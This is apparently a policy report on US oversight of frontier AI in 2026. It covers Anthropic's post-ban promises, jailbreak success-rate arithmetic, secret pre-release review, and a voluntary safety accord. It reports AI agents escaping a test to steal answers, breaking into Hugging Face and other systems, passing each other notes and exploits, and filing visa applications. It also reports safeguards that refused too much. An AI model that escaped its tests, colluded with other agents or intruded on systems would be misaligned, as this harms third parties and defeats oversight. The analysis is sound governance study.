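Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If an attack could be worded in 100 ways, one of which always worked while the other 99 never did, the filter would stop 99% of attempts, averaged over the wordings. A person who picked one wording at random and repeated it 100 times would have a 1% chance of success, while a person who tried every wording once would be certain to succeed. The 63% figure lies between these two cases. Attackers also learn from failure, and Fable 5 makes this slightly easier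 by notifying users when it blocks a request. But Anthropic might notice the attempts and close the account. If it closed the account after ten tries, the chance of a success would fall to about 10%, at least until the attacker opened another account.

Outside testers now publish figures of this kind. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed about 76% of the time against the first model and almost always against the second. These results are only illustrative, because the published rates are averages over different attacks, but they show how little a small failure rate guarantees.

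One success may also be harmless, because the answer might fall inside the safety margin or be something a much weaker model would have given. And a real attack may need several answers. If it needs five, and the attacker gets 100 independent tries at each, the chance of getting all five is only about 10%. A universal jailbreak would remove that protection, because whatever worked for the first answer would probably work for the other four.

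### A version Anthropic could be caught breaking

A first promise with a breach that someone could establish might read as follows. The numbers are only for illustration.

> Until 30 June 2027, Anthropic will score every reported cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 or its successors within three days, on a scale agreed with CAISI. CAISI may change the score. Within seven days of a score of 3 or 4, Anthropic will deploy a safeguard that stops at least 99% of attempts in a test set that CAISI writes and keeps secret. Each month Anthropic will send CAISI a dated log of reports, scores and repairs. If it misses a deadline, it will block all cybersecurity requests to the affected model until the model passes.

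If a report arrives on 1 September, CAISI scores it 3 on 3 September, and the safeguard stops only 96% of the test set on 10 September, Anthropic is in breach, however hard its engineers worked. A court would find this standard much easier to apply than "address". In 2018, a US appeals court threw out an order requiring the laboratory LabMD to keep "reasonable" data security because the order was too vague to enforce. Officials might also be willing to use the penalty, since it affects only one kind of request and leaves the model working for everyone else.

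However, the redraft doesn't cover stolen weights or models that cause harm without a jailbreak. It also loses most of the promise to "proactively detect", because the time limit starts only when somebody reports a problem. The contract could add 200 hours of internal testing each quarter, but a team can log those hours without testing thoroughly.

Anthropic could also pass the test by blocking nearly every request. To prevent that, CAISI would need a second test set of harmless requests, and the parties would have to negotiate a limit on how many of those the model may refuse. Arguments about whether Anthropic had "addressed" a risk would become arguments about whether a jailbreak was level 2 or level 3. The government would also lose some discretion, because Anthropic could cite the agreement if threatened with a ban over a level 1 jailbreak. Officials who want the freedom to act on a hunch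 may well prefer the original wording.

### Working "diligently" on releases and future models

"Diligently" makes this a promise of effort. Refusing to meet officials would break it, but disagreeing with them after a month of meetings probably wouldn't. The government is well placed to check because it takes part in the meetings, but outsiders would hear about a failure only if one side complained.

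The word "releases" leaves a bigger disagreement unresolved, about whether Anthropic must consult the government before a launch or get its consent. On X, Lutnick described the work of the previous two weeks as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In its own list, Anthropic offers access and testing before a "broad release" but doesn't mention approval. If CAISI found a serious flaw two days before a launch and asked for a month's delay, Anthropic would already have done what it promised in its list by letting CAISI test the model. Under the letter, launching the next morning without a conversation would look like a breach, though launching after a week of serious talks might not.

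The letter also covers all "future models", while Anthropic's commitment to early access covers only those that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". The letter would cover a small, cheap model, but the commitment very likely would not. An upgrade to an existing model might or might not fall under the commitment, and only Anthropic could decide, because the decision has to be made before the government sees the model. Yet the government's own tests would be the best evidence of whether the model advances the frontier.

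The letter's promises are harder to apply to models that stay inside the company. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had built two successors to Mythos 5 and that its staff were heavily using the stronger one, known as Model 2. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Model 2 is plainly a future model, so "protocols and standards" might cover it. But a promise of access before broad release never takes effect if the company doesn't release the model, even if it is very capable and attractive to thieves.

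The duty also has no stated end. UNIDROIT's rules for commercial contracts let either side end an agreement of indefinite length by giving reasonable notice. If the same rule applied here, Anthropic could lawfully end its commitment that way, though doing so would be risky.

### Reporting "any malicious activity"

The word "any" makes the reporting promise broader than officials can want, though it sounds like the firmest of the three because a report either reaches the government or doesn't. If Fable 5 had 100 million users and one in 10,000 tried something malicious each month, Anthropic would have to send the government 10,000 reports a month, most of them about clumsy phishing emails.

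Anthropic's list limits the duty to "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", which the company will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify" officials about. This is more workable, but it lets Anthropic decide what is significant, and a company that fears another ban has a reason to define the word narrowly.

Anthropic's wording is broader than the government's in one respect, because it covers significant jailbreaks even when no malicious activity is involved. Amazon's researchers meant no harm, so read literally, the letter might not have required Anthropic to report the finding that led to the June order. Anthropic's own list would require a report if the finding was significant, but the company maintains that it was minor. The finding might therefore fall outside the reporting duty in both texts.

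"Malicious" also implies intent, which is hard to infer from a prompt and even harder when no person meant any harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed on 30 July that the company's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and it is far from clear that "malicious" covers those break-ins.

Anthropic also can't see all activity. Its agreements with some business customers mean it keeps none of their conversations, which makes it hard to spot an attacker who spreads a job over many innocent-looking requests. In September, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) described a new system that combines this arrangement with automated monitoring. The system entered public testing in November, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*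 (Kovacs, 2026) explains that the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud. That is good for privacy and better than no monitoring, but it leaves the evidence with a customer who has promised the Commerce Department nothing. A duty to "inform" can sensibly cover only what Anthropic knows, and the letter does not require Anthropic to find out more.

### What a breach would cost

Lutnick wrote that the controls "are withdrawn" and that a licence is "no longer required". In the passages he published, neither statement depends on Anthropic's later conduct. He could instead have suspended the controls for 90 days at a time, or kept them and issued a licence with the promises as conditions. Breaking a licence condition is itself an export violation, so breaking any of the promises would then have exposed Anthropic to the export statute's heavy penalties. By ending the licence requirement,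 he gave up the easiest way to punish a breach.

The remaining ways to enforce the promise are mostly indirect. Anthropic might be liable if it misled the department, though the duty to correct earlier statements may not outlast the order. Consumer-protection law can apply to a company that misdescribes its security to the public, but Anthropic made the promise in the letter to the government. Customers and staff could leave if Anthropic broke it. Otherwise, the government's main option is to issue another order like the one of 12 June.

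The threat of a new order may be enough to make Anthropic keep its promises. The government wouldn't have to prove a breach and, according to Jeffrey Kessler, wouldn't need sign-off from other departments. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, as teiss noted, and few investors would want its best product withdrawn for another three weeks. The vague wording may also have some benefit, because a developer that doesn't know exactly what would break its promises may be more cautious.

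That case is fairly strong for large, visible failures. If criminals used a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 to shut down a hospital network, Anthropic would know, even without a contract, that the government might take the model away. The threat is much weaker for smaller failures. The government would be unlikely to take a model away from millions of people because Anthropic reported a misuse pattern three weeks late, and Anthropic knows this. A fine of $100,000 for each late report would probably be a better deterrent, even though it is a far smaller punishment.

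The threat is also poorly suited to making developers keep their promises. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable 5 before they banned it. If so, cooperation did not protect the company, and the lesson for developers is to stay on good terms with officials, which is not quite the same as keeping promises.

A bigger problem is that the threat of a new order discourages Anthropic from meeting its duty to report jailbreaks, since any jailbreak it discloses might trigger that order. Anthropic can reasonably argue that hiding a flaw outsiders are likely to find would be riskier, since Amazon's report reached the government without Anthropic's help. That argument is weak for flaws that only Anthropic's staff can see.

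### The record from July to December 2026

The best outside evidence on Fable 5's safeguards came a month after its return. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four frontier models. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. A judge can now compare Anthropic with similar firms, which wasn't possible in June, and the comparison favours Anthropic. But safeguards that hold in one test can still be broken. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

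Later releases are harder to judge. Anthropic said in June that it would reduce false alarms, and on 9 November it launched Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing this version blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

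That could well be true, since most of the blocked requests may have been harmless, but the percentages can't confirm it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 cybersecurity blocks had stopped a real attacker. Removing 600 blocks might still leave all 30 attackers blocked, or might let 20 of them through, and the headline figure would be the same. The model behind the safeguards has also grown stronger, so a failure is now more dangerous even if failures are as rare as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two products still share one underlying model. Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards, found 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test.

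The clearest sign of restraint came on 30 November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei postponed Anthropic's next model because the classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He added that the delay might grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Delaying a frontier model is expensive, and a company that took the word "proactively" seriously would do it. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the decision. Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own choice and an example to competitors, and Anthropic itself set the standard that the classifiers had not met.

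Anthropic's search for intrusions by its own models reflects less well on the company. Anthropic began it only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan missed a fourth case. Anthropic did then greatly widen the search and notify everyone affected.

On cooperation over releases, the visible change is in who can use Mythos. In June Lutnick controlled the list of approved organisations. By November organisations were applying to Anthropic's own verification programmes, and Pogorelec reports that business customers outside those programmes could use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product. Officials may have agreed to all of this, or may have stopped asking. The public can't tell which, or whether CAISI saw each new model early enough for its findings to matter. Anthropic does publish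 some information about unreleased models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers Model 2 and describes how the company monitors its staff's use of such systems, but parts of the public version are redacted.

The reporting promise has left the least evidence. Anthropic has made some serious incidents public, so the government knows about at least those. Only the company and perhaps a few officials know how many other reports it sent, how soon it sent them, and which incidents it considered too minor to report. A count of reports would be weak evidence, because a low number could mean that little happened, that Anthropic missed a lot, or that it did not report what it found. Finding out which would require comparing the reports with Anthropic's internal logs, and the promise gives nobody the right to see those logs.

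## Review before release by agreement: the June 2026 executive order, GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to settle such matters by agreement. The order invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release, and it gave agencies 60 days to write a framework for these reviews. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the agencies had finished, so the company and the government improvised. The agencies met their deadline at the start of August, but the White House decided not to publish the framework.

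### What the order provides

In May, the White House postponed signing a nearly identical draft of the order after it had already invited AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies the length of the government's early access as the main difference between the two versions. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. If the best open-weight models are a year behind the best closed ones, a 90-day wait uses up about a quarter of a developer's commercial lead, and a 30-day wait about 8%.

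The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share the work. They must consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce does not lead.

Their first task is to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order mentions no other kind of ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's AI Act, which uses public criteria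 to sort systems by risk.

The second task is the voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to help defend critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get access to such tools.

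The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 July, the government could have it from 1 June. The order sets no date for the public launch, which might follow a week or a year after the partner release. Because the wording is "up to" 30 days, a developer that gave officials access only two days before the partner release would still be within it.

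If the testers find something alarming, the developer has no duty to fix it, and officials gain no power to delay the launch.

Section 3(c) makes the scheme voluntary by providing that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence. The clause does not ban licensing under other laws, however, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under those laws. Section 5 also bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government, so a developer that officials forced into preclearance would have to base its lawsuit on a statute or the Constitution.

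### The testing agreements that came first

Some developers were already giving government testers early access. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", and it reported 40 evaluations to date, according to SenX AI's newsletter *Daily AI News* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* adds that CAISI announced continued deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Together, these five developers make most of the leading American closed models.

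These agreements are decent evidence that companies will submit to testing without the threat of a ban, though the companies signed them at a tense time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials in Washington in April, and by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to be able to block them. A company might well have signed in May to make that milder option more likely.

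A count of 40 evaluations indicates that access is fairly routine, but it doesn't measure how often testers found a serious problem or whether a developer changed anything as a result. An agreement to be tested commits a developer to following a procedure, so the developer can fully comply by handing over the model, reading the results and launching on schedule.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

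OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. The government asked it to hold back the release, and on 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview instead of a general launch. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of partners with access at about 20. The preview covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

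Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as though OpenAI notified the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, and that OpenAI described the process as sending names and getting feedback. Techopedia goes further, describing an internal OpenAI memo, first reported by The Information, about approving access customer by customer. It also describes a reported call in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval.

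"Feedback" could mean that OpenAI only had to notify officials or that it needed their approval. If officials had objected to a bank on the list, OpenAI could have let the bank in anyway under a notification requirement, but doing so would have broken the arrangement if approval was required. Either way, OpenAI was hoping for a general launch within weeks, so it was unlikely to ignore an objection.

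OpenAI reported that Sol did not cross the "Cyber Critical" threshold, which marks the most dangerous class in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI's published threshold therefore did not determine when the public got the model. The company conceded that no threshold can capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It may have wanted some kind of preview anyway, but it clearly did not want this one. In the same announcement, it wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best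 tools from users, including cyber defenders.

That objection has some force. The executive order treats early access as a head start for defenders, and 20 organisations with two weeks' lead can fix flaws before attackers get the same model. But for a hospital outside that group, the preview only delayed the launch. Giving thousands of partners early access would do more good, though it would also make it harder to keep the model from attackers.

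On the evening of 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI had run more tests and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. It mentions no promise by OpenAI like the ones in Anthropic's letter. If OpenAI made none, it took on no new duty that it could later break, because the condition was the delay itself, which ended at launch.

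This process was much better for customers than the one Anthropic's customers went through, because nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 and then suddenly lost access to the model. A review before release may cost a developer a few weeks of sales, but a ban after release also hurts everyone who relied on the model.

Google said on 21 July that it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There was still no finished framework. Google had agreed to pre-release testing in May, so it might have shared the model even if the government had not intervened with Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

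### A framework for those in the room

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published before officials met the companies on 4 August, reports that even the largest developers had yet to see the details, so they had presumably commented on an earlier or partial version. At the meeting, held at the White House, officials went through the framework with staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini reports that various smaller companies also attended.

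The framework may not have been final. Forlini describes the companies as reviewing a "current draft" and suggesting another event. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to the arrangement.

The order classifies the cyber benchmarking but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to see. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor asked for a fuller reason and got no reply. *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* also cites people who knew about the meeting as saying that officials planned a public event later that month to promote the framework, which most of the audience would not have been able to read.

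The public knows the framework's contents only from people who were briefed. Their accounts in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) agree that a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A model that would have been the best in the world in May might be third-best by July, so a developer planning a July launch would want to know which month's standard applies. The definition also differs from the executive order's, which depends on cyber ability alone and makes no exception for open models.

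The reported rules for handling models are more concrete. During the review, a model must be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who opens it and limits on employees' access. Nolan interprets these limits as applying to the developer's own staff, which would burden a company whose engineers use their newest model every day. This would also be one of the few rules that apply to a model before anyone outside the company has it. But the order mentions "insider-risk" protections only for the government's access, so the limits may apply only to the copy that officials are testing.

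Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This timing makes sense for testing safeguards, which developers often finish late, but it does little about danger during development. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. According to Nolan's summary of a conference talk, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving each other notes and sharing partial exploits. A review of the finished product would have come too late to stop that.

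Three officials lead the review jointly, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. They are National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick. A developer could satisfy one of them and then face objections from another. This may already have happened to Anthropic with Fable 5, if officials did approve the model before the Commerce Department banned it.

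### Why leave out open-weight models?

The framework excludes open-weight models, and reportedly includes a line that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, which makes testing before release most valuable for open-weight models.

There are still reasons to exclude open-weight models. The ones that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to send their weights to the NSA a month before release. A voluntary scheme would mostly slow down American open-weight developers, who are trying to compete with those companies. Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang is a prominent advocate of open models, attended the meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)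 notes that Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. There is no public evidence that Huang's visit changed the text.

Nolan reports that some open-weight developers worry the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that the government has looked at, and some companies don't know whether they could submit an open model even if they wanted to. The exclusion may not last. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

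### Attempts to get the text

On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the administration about its handling of frontier models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, they complain of a "black-box" process and argue that a developer that can't tell what will upset officials will make its model refuse too much. They cite a frontier model whose refusals hindered investigations of security breaches. Their argument also fits what happened to Fable 5, whose repaired classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often. The senators predict that customers who find American models unreliable, or fear losing them suddenly, may then switch to Chinese ones. MeriTalk reports that they asked for an answer within 30 days and for a framework in statute.

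On 9 September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the scheme is voluntary but objects to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to models. CBS News reported the next day that the White House still hadn't released the framework. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that on 6 October two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced the still-unpublished framework. No official text seems to have appeared since.

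### Is the scheme voluntary?

Many observers think the arrangement is voluntary in name only. In the Yicai report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a system of "soft compliance". Ji thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime that has existed since Mythos. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more burdensome than anything President Biden's administration did.

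The administration rejects this. When Axios reported that OpenAI had got a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

That is an accurate description of the law on GPT-5.6, at least on the public evidence. Nobody has pointed to a statute or an order that forbade OpenAI to launch on 26 June. The official also said the executive order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates section 3(c). R Street overstates the order in the same way when it complains that the June ban on Anthropic imposed what the order had ruled out. The Commerce Department acted under export law, which the order did not change. The ban did conflict with the order's language about "working collaboratively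 with the private sector", but that is a non-binding statement of policy.

Whether OpenAI could have refused in practice is a separate question, and the answer may differ for the two things the government wanted. The first was a chance to test the model. Developers had agreed to such testing dozens of times before June, some of them for years, and the burden on them is small. There is no strong reason to doubt that they agree willingly.

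The other was a delay, with officials having a say over who got access. OpenAI publicly objected to this on the day it complied, and said it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That suggests OpenAI expected a launch without the government's goodwill to lead to less availability, which it would be unlikely to expect if it believed the decision was entirely its own. Lutnick's reported phone call, if it happened as described, supports the same interpretation.

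The best test would be a developer that refused officials' requests and kept its product on the market. The closest case was on 12 June, when, by David Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and the ban followed. Anthropic disputes parts of that account, but it could still have influenced OpenAI two weeks later if OpenAI believed the outline.

This doesn't make every future review compulsory. A government criticized for banning one model might hesitate to ban another, and a developer with a less alarming model could probably skip the process without trouble. Many companies with weaker systems won't be covered. The pressure to agree to review is likely to be strongest for the few models that officials already fear, which are also the ones where refusing would matter.

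### What secrecy does to enforcement

When a framework is unpublished, only the government can establish a breach, and perhaps the company too if officials have given it the whole text.

Suppose the unpublished framework expects developers to give officials 30 days of access before partners get a model, and one developer gives them only 12. Officials would notice, and they might complain, or they might let it pass because they liked the company or wanted the model themselves. A member of Congress, a customer or an investor who learned of the 12 days could not tell whether the developer had fallen short, or whether officials had held a rival to the full 30. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that a system with no published criteria and no appeal invites this sort of discrimination, and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic gives them a real reason to worry.

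Secrecy also weakens the developer's position. The 30-day limit is in the published order, so a company could complain openly if officials asked for 60. But suppose the framework forbids officials to keep a copy of the model after the review, and they keep one anyway. The company could point to the text in a private meeting, but it would have a much harder time persuading the press or Congress, who have never seen the rule. A small company may not even know the rule exists. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favours the big firms that have read the rules. Smaller companies were also at the August meeting, which weakens that argument a little, but a firm that wasn't invited and approaches the frontier next year would have to decide whether to join a process whose rules it can't read.

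The administration has a fair case for keeping part of the framework secret. If it published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to score just under the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities the NSA doesn't check. Details of where a model is stored during the review could help thieves. These are reasons to classify the tests and the storage arrangements, but not to withhold how many days of access the government expects, who decides, what a company must do if testers find a flaw, or how it can object.

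In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups complain that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow "even their own commitments to security and safety". They want mandatory standards and independent audits, which only Congress could fully provide. The White House could take a smaller step without Congress by publishing a list of the models that officials received, with the date each one arrived and the date its developer released it. The list would reveal nothing about the tests.

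## The September 2026 accord: "morally binding" promises and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump at the White House. Their promises included having outside auditors check their safety controls, which Anthropic had not offered in June. The accord followed disclosures that summer that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other companies' systems.

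### The intrusions of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its own models had carried it out. The models had escaped a controlled test and were trying to steal the answers to it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, Meta reported an incident in August, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. This list includes only cases that developers looked for, found and chose to publish.

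As far as the companies have said, no malicious user was involved in these incidents, which makes them different from the jailbreak behind the June export order. A classifier that screens users' requests does little when a model does something no user asked for.

OpenAI faces a class action in a California state court. The plaintiffs accuse it of breaking the state's computer-fraud law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI promised a technical report once it had finished a review with outside advisers.

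The administration also had political reasons to respond. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The midterm elections were five weeks away. But Trump did not want new rules, which left a voluntary agreement as the remaining option. On the morning of the signing, he promised that the government would not limit AI development.

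### What the companies signed

Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both sell other developers' frontier models through their cloud services. The two-page document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence".

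Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises to take four steps:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, how closely a model pursues the goals its developer intends), during training as well as after release.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
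3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of its board of directors receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

"Robust" is a weak requirement, since a company could call almost any controls robust. But the same sentence also requires the companies to "ensure" that their models don't break into computer systems or use them in ways nobody intended. Taken literally, that is a promise of a result, so a company would be in breach if its model broke into a stranger's server, however careful the company had been. This goes well beyond anything Anthropic promised in June.

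The six chief executives probably didn't mean to guarantee this. On a more lenient reading, the controls must be designed to prevent break-ins, so a company that built them in good faith would have kept its promise even if they failed. The White House's later wording, that the companies will monitor alignment "to ensure" that models behave, fits this reading better.

The accord covers models in training. This improves on reviewing nearly finished products, because OpenAI's models did their damage before release.

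The signatories added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and that they would take the steps whether or not anyone required them to. This doesn't commit any of them to supporting a bill, but a company that signed the accord would find it awkward to tell Congress that outside audits are unworkable.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". House Speaker Mike Johnson more precisely described "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text does not make a model's release depend on any of the four steps, so under the accord a signatory with no auditor could launch its next model without anyone's permission. The accord bears on release indirectly, by giving officials a list of things to ask about when they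 decide whether to trust a developer's new model.

### What "morally binding" might be worth

Trump expected the companies to enforce the accord by "policing each other", because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. This is partly plausible, since Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to a worldwide ban and companies know what a competitor's finding could do to them. But a competitor can test only what is on sale. It can't see whether Google's internal team has any authority, or whether OpenAI's monitoring detects a model that leaves its test environment.

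Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, sharply criticized the pledge. Khanna (2026) wrote that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated it, that it had no penalties or timeline, and that "we do not let airlines certify their own planes and grade each other". The comparison is imperfect because the US regulator lets Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its aircraft. But they work under a regulator that can ground the plane, and the accord has no equivalent.

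Companies that write their own promises will also tend to promise what they already do. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some of the accord's steps were already in place in some form. For instance, OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee, which was overseeing the review of July's Hugging Face attack (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026) but had not prevented the attack.

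Even so, the accord may have some legal weight. The six companies made these promises in public, where customers and investors could rely on them, whereas Anthropic made its June promises to the Commerce Department. A company that advertised an independent auditor and didn't have one could face legal claims for misleading people. Anthropic has particular reason to be careful about what it tells investors because it is preparing to list its shares. If all six companies hire auditors, a court might one day treat an outside audit as part of what a reasonable developer does. These arguments are much stronger for a plain factual claim, such as "we have an auditor", than for a word like "robust", which is hard to prove false.

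### The task force and the visa applications

Trump first talked about a board of about ten people to oversee the industry. By October he had four officials leading a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The window closes on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules.

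By then the task force had already taken its first "action", according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It was responding to an incident in which, a State Department spokesman said, an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

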